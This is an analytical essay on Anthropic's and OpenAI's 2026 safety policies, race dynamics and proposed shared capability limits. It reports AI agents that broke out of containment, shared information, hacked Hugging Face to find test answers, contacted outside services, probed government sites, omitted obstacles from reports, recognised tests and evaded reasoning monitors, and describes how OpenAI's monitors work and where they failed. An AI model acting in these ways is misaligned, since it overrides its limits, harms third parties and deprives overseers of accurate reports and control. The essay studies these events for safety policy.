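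By version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two alternative tests for the threshold. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress runs at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second test also requires that automation plausibly be a large part of the cause and that the trend seem likely to speed up further.

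In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of that progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9).

Under the July revision, this test is also not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, the yearly gain without AI might fall from ninefold to threefold, and AI research tools might bring it back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one (3 × 3 = 9), but the observed rate would not have changed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may well stay steady. The drawback is that people could come to depend heavily on AI for research without the models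 reaching the threshold, unless they met the test for replacing staff.

Anthropic applied this version in its *Risk Report* of August 2026. It concluded that its models could not replace its researchers and that AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of two. Part of the evidence came from a test of whether models could find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An internal model, "Model 2", scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its researchers. It rated the overall risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed this reasoning in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the threshold had not been met but expected the risk to rise fast.

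According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model in-house protects against misuse by customers, but it does much less to reduce the risks from theft or from automated research, which happens inside the company. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still protected its weights only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover attacks by states.

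In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but it is unclear which part. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force on 2 December.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise is that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

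Take two developers, A and B, who can each pause until safeguards are ready or go ahead. Each values leading at 100, being level at 80, trailing at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. There is no risk if both pause, a 10% chance of catastrophe if one goes ahead and a 15% chance if both do. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B goes ahead |
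|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 80, 80 | 54, 90 |
| A goes ahead | 90, 54 | 68, 68 |

A gains by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 68 although both would prefer 80. Anthropic's argument holds here, because a developer that pauses alone loses 14 points and a 10% risk still remains. The developers therefore need an enforceable agreement.

If the chance of catastrophe is 30% with one developer going ahead and 40% with both, each developer now does best by doing what the other does. If B pauses, A gets 80 by pausing and 70 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 42 by pausing and 48 by going ahead. Good evidence that a rival is pausing would therefore be enough to stop both, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits this situation. If the risk with both going ahead is 50% instead, A gets 42 by pausing and 40 by going ahead when B goes ahead,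 so A should pause whatever B does.

With these values, a lone pause is the better choice whenever joining the race would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than a quarter. That threshold depends on how bad it is to trail. Someone who doesn't care which company leads would pause to avoid any added risk. Anthropic would answer that the public should care, because a careful leader makes the whole industry safer. This is possible, but the August report also acknowledged that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Some train their models on Claude's answers, others use Claude in their research, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. Joining the race would then add risk beyond that from Anthropic's own models.

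Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied how competition erodes safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids catastrophe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The "enmity" e therefore measures how much the teams mind losing. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses

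s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in catastrophe. With five teams, 80% do. If losing mattered half as much to the two teams, both would choose full safety.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level only as high as its lead divided by e, because at any higher level a rival would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. In the two-team example with e = 1, the average lead is one third, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 67%. Publishing a model's capabilities can therefore make a race more dangerous, unless rivals also learn something that lets them trust each other.

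Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead closely resembles the choice of the leader in this model, which uses its lead to work on safety and stops delaying when the lead runs out. The promise requires little more caution than self-interest would, although a real company might be less careful than that.

The model supports Anthropic's worry about competition better than its conclusion that a careful developer should stay in the race. All the teams in the model are equally willing to cut corners on safety, so it does not show what a more responsible team would achieve by staying. Anthropic's case requires it to be more careful than its rivals, but any developer can believe that about itself, including the least careful one. If they all believe it, at least one must be wrong. Each developer can also truthfully call its own share of the risk small, even though ten developers that each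 add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe create a total chance of about 18%.

Under Version 3.0, if Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high but justifies going ahead because its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation. These disclosures would let outsiders see if the justification is weak, but they would not prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

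### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have sent a far stronger signal than a report that admits to high risk and defends carrying on. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They preferred an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep or an escape clause that rewarded it for playing down its share of the risk. They still objected that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". If the problem really is competition, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and it could have promised more on its own with little sacrifice, such as board approval before releasing the most capable models.

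Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026. He accepted that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but held that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. His best evidence is how Anthropic's employees had described the policy. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted Anthropic held to account.

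Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he granted that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, admitted that the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to cooperate, and argued that the new commitments made Anthropic more transparent in ways outsiders could check.

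Karnofsky is right about the text, and the critics are right about how Anthropic's staff presented it. The loss of trust matters in practice because the commitments in Appendix A work only if developers believe one another's claims about safety, and a rival that saw Anthropic withdraw one conditional promise has less reason to rely on another.

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the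 Future of Life Institute. Techkoll reported that the institute also criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread but not what the signatories want it to do instead. The policy gives the charge of racing some support, because Anthropic must take precautions when a model crosses the automated-research threshold but does not have to stop unless one of the cases in Appendix A applies.

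Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a general answer to such criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, where he argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. This one may qualify if it lasts, but it applies to general release, whereas Anthropic's 2023 promise also covered training.

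## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its training pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Like Anthropic, it wrote its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training twice, delayed one model and held back another. These decisions show how a company's own rule works when following it costs money, though only some followed from a threshold in the framework.

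### The High and Critical levels

The 2023 version covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop the model further only if every score was high or lower.

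In April 2025 OpenAI cut the framework to three main categories and two levels, High and Critical, and moved persuasion to its other policies. A model was now rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Category | High | Critical |
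|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training make known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
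| AI self-improvement | Equals a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does research better than human scientists, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the reason for this earlier requirement in cybersecurity. Criminals can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but a model that can break into well-defended systems might do so on its own while still inside the laboratory.

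The 2025 version did not specify which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, but required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked them out. Anthropic had likewise left its higher levels largely undefined. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the leaders have a lot of room for judgement.

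### Two promises about rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first

- confirm that this has really happened;
- judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

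The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model protect little if people can get the same help from another. The drawback is that developers then only have to be more careful than the least careful one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause to explain its decisions in August 2026, but it predicted that month that many other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities, which could make the clause matter.

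OpenAI's 2018 Charter had promised nearly the opposite response to a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the promise. It left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outsider to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had already reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If Brockman is right, the promise can no longer take effect, because no rival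 can reach AGI before OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, gained internet access they were not supposed to have and began to share information. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, about as large as OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the activity.

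The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mainly to look for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some tried riskier and riskier methods.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by an agent and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarms went off three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that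 its own models were responsible.

OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, criticised the failure to watch the agents' activity. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling this "101 of agent monitoring".

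The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating, so the requirement did not apply to the model behind the attack. The requirement for safeguards before release did not apply either, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted without waiting to establish that its model had crossed the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and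 planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

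OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new requirements, whereas the 2025 framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the new requirements were that specification, but this means it was setting the standard for Critical models while developing one that it wanted to release.

### The August pause and its safeguards

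On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Many tasks involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems. Other research and product work continued.

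The best-known pause of the summer seems to have followed an accident more than a test result, so it is easy to give the framework too much credit for it. OpenAI wrote in September that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. Fortune (2026) also attributes the pause to the incident, and it attributes the further security restrictions to the evidence about Astra. However, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the two causes probably overlapped.

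The new safeguards separated risky work from the internet and from other internal networks, so that a single failure should not let a model escape. OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It required monitoring of Astra whenever that model used tools. Because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, these requirements extended safeguards during development to models below Critical and narrowed the gap that the July attack had exposed.

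The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary and staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

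OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Work that used to take 100 units of computing power therefore takes 120, so a fixed supply gets about 17% less done. For a company short of chips, that reduction is substantial but not prohibitive.

The monitors depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought. This is a weakness because, as Forlini notes, research by Anthropic and others has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there.

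OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework to cover training and release together. Most of the thresholds dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and models were now reaching levels that had been hypothetical then. A rewrite was sensible after July, but it meant that OpenAI would be changing the rule just as its strictest level came into use.

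### The first Critical model goes on sale

OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after the new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and use them in working attacks.

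In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September. The formal rating therefore did not delay the release. The delay came from the statement of 7 August and lasted just under four weeks at most.

OpenAI justified the release partly with jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but not enough by itself, because an attacker who tries ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore added classifiers and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It accepted that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate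 work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

The other results concerned what the model does without a malicious user. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour it was looking for, but weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble the one in July.

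### The September halt

On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The alert met the 30-minute target set in August. If OpenAI counted it among the most serious alerts, the response took far longer than the 30 minutes allowed.

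On 25 September OpenAI announced a wider halt, covering training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. Earlier that day it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The agents did not appear to have revealed any non-public information, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. It abandoned training the model that had got out and planned a new run with better alignment.

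Three days later OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also been one of the causes of the July attack.

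The framework's thresholds measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber abilities, so none of the thresholds explains this decision. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. In the quoted remarks, Jain did not say which test it had failed or by how much.

### The evidence for resuming

Training resumed on 1 October, six days after OpenAI announced the halt. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for resuming, or its account of the evidence, until three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October). It had cut off frontier training from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a data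 compression tool that much of the web relies on, and OpenAI reported it to the tool's developers.

Attacking one's own defences tests them much better than checking them against a list, but finding and fixing flaws does not show how many remain. One way to estimate that number is to have two teams search independently and compare their results. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 10, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about a quarter of all flaws, which suggests a total of 40. Together they have found 25, leaving about 15. If the two teams think alike, they will miss the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. This is a particular problem when both teams consist of similar AI models, and a reason to bring in outsiders.

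Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems), had done some of this work in a pilot review earlier in the year and published the results on 22 October. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outsiders could find serious problems in a system that OpenAI was already relying on. These flaws were separate from the ones that OpenAI's agents found, so they do not show that the decision to resume was wrong.

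On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI had proposed a more demanding standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, although OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The tests that OpenAI described in October cover one part of such a case, whether the model can get out. A full case would also have to argue that the model is unlikely to try and that staff can stop it if it does, which was especially important after the failed shutdown in September.

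### GPT-6.2 Astra and the standard for release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life, a much broader approach than a rule that applies mainly before release. OpenAI contains models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release.

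The test results were mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, a safety report published with the model, also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, notes that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

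OpenAI seems to weigh a model's results together and give a lot of weight to unauthorised actions, which would explain why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. It evidently does not require each model to be safer than the last in every respect, which is defensible, since few models improve on every measure at once. But the decline in two areas matters more than an average score would show, because good test results are less informative when a model recognises tests, and a model that evades monitors weakens the safeguard on which OpenAI has spent so much computing power.

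### A real cost and an interested judge

The events of August are evidence that a written threshold can lead a company to stop work. OpenAI had defined Critical cyber ability before any of its models came near it. When Astra came near it, OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence, told the public within a day and delayed a flagship product in a highly competitive market. It could have argued that the tests were inconclusive, or dropped the threshold as Anthropic had done with AI R&D-4.

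The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but the lost time was probably worth far more.

The threshold accounts for only part of the slowdown, though. The training pauses of July and September followed incidents, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. In each case OpenAI acted at its own discretion, for reasons the framework did not cover. This was more careful than the framework required, but outsiders cannot count on OpenAI to do the same next time.

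OpenAI also set the test, judged the result and lifted each pause itself. Under the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA, by contrast, researchers who had built a safer bacterium had to wait for the NIH's director to certify it. Nobody outside OpenAI had to certify its training systems before 1 October, and OpenAI had made its own confidence the condition for resuming. METR and Redwood could investigate and publish, but they had no power to keep a run paused.

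Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to learn that something has gone wrong. In September it adopted a voluntary reporting scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published its first six reports. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Preparedness Framework did not require this much disclosure, but the disclosure sometimes came late. TechSpot reports that an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June and that the authorities heard of it only in September.

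None of this means that OpenAI judged badly. Its engineers know the systems best, and an outside body with less access might have approved the restart sooner or blocked it for no good reason. But the wider halt ended within a week of its announcement, and Astra's release slipped by less than a month. A company can absorb such short delays without losing its place among the leaders, so they do not show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build and a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI's leaders seem to doubt that one company should face that choice alone, since in November they proposed common limits for all developers. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, could judge these decisions more independently, but only if they can see the evidence before training resumes.

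## Proposals for shared limits on AI capability

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to rivals that don't. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for this reason. OpenAI's halts in training lasted only days or weeks. In autumn 2026, leaders of both companies proposed limits that every leading developer would share. They wanted pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. They disagreed about what to measure and who should enforce the limits.

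### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

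Amodei had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any serious way, so researchers could not have used the time to study those dangers. Current models do show how things go wrong. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not come in order:

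- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outsiders the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
- Coordination among democracies: developers there agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

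Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on these evaluators, because a developer will be reluctant to slow down unless it can tell that its rivals are slowing down too.

Coordination among democracies can provide only a limited amount of extra time. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American developers alone slowed down, they would use up that lead about when Amodei expects the extra time to start making a large difference. Some rivals learn from American models, so they might slow down too, but the plan probably can't provide an extra year or two without its third step.

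### A speed limit on self-improving AI

In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He did propose legislation for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
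- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a training run as well as a release.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A qualified agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

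Parekh observes that the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train, and that this idea drew the least attention. The thresholds would legally bind every frontier developer to something like the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and later dropped. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but came to prefer thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer.

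The "speed limit" is a waiting period, which Amodei suggests should initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days and which an agency could lengthen. It is meant to separate the two ends of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that companies have long used models for, such as writing code to filter data. At the far end, which AI has not reached, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding.

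Anthropic has begun with 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh lists its other voluntary steps, which Amodei describes as experiments. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, after dozens had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. These steps came with the pause in general releases. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to be ruinous.

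The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the delay Amodei said would matter. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep improving capabilities with the previous model.

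Häggström concludes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whether or not its rivals do. Amodei disagrees with the premise because he believes AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. It is harder to answer the objection that the 14-day wait adds very little time, though it may show that a waiting period is workable.

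### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want OpenAI to keep building smarter AI, but within limits that keep people in control. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

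Downes calls this "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh, because a limit that rises when safeguards are ready can still hold people back, as the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA did. But as Parekh notes, OpenAI doesn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

Altman added that the limits could also rise "as human capabilities grow", in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). This makes sense if the aim is to keep people in control. But AI tools make people more capable, so progress in AI could help to justify raising the limits.

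In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed that developers track progress by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

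### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token at a time. To calculate its loss, researchers give it text that they kept out of its training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability) over N tokens, and

perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, so the loss is their average, about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better.

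KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI takes its measurements on its own internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses, which convert to these perplexities:

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
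| about 0.76 | 2.14 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

Pachocki chose loss as the measure because, in his view, the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful longer than many benchmarks, which models have outgrown.

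A limit triggered by loss could apply before a dangerous model exists, whereas capability evaluations need a fairly complete model to test. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, fewer than people tend to assume. Some of these models were the most capable of their time.

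### Kaplan's three objections

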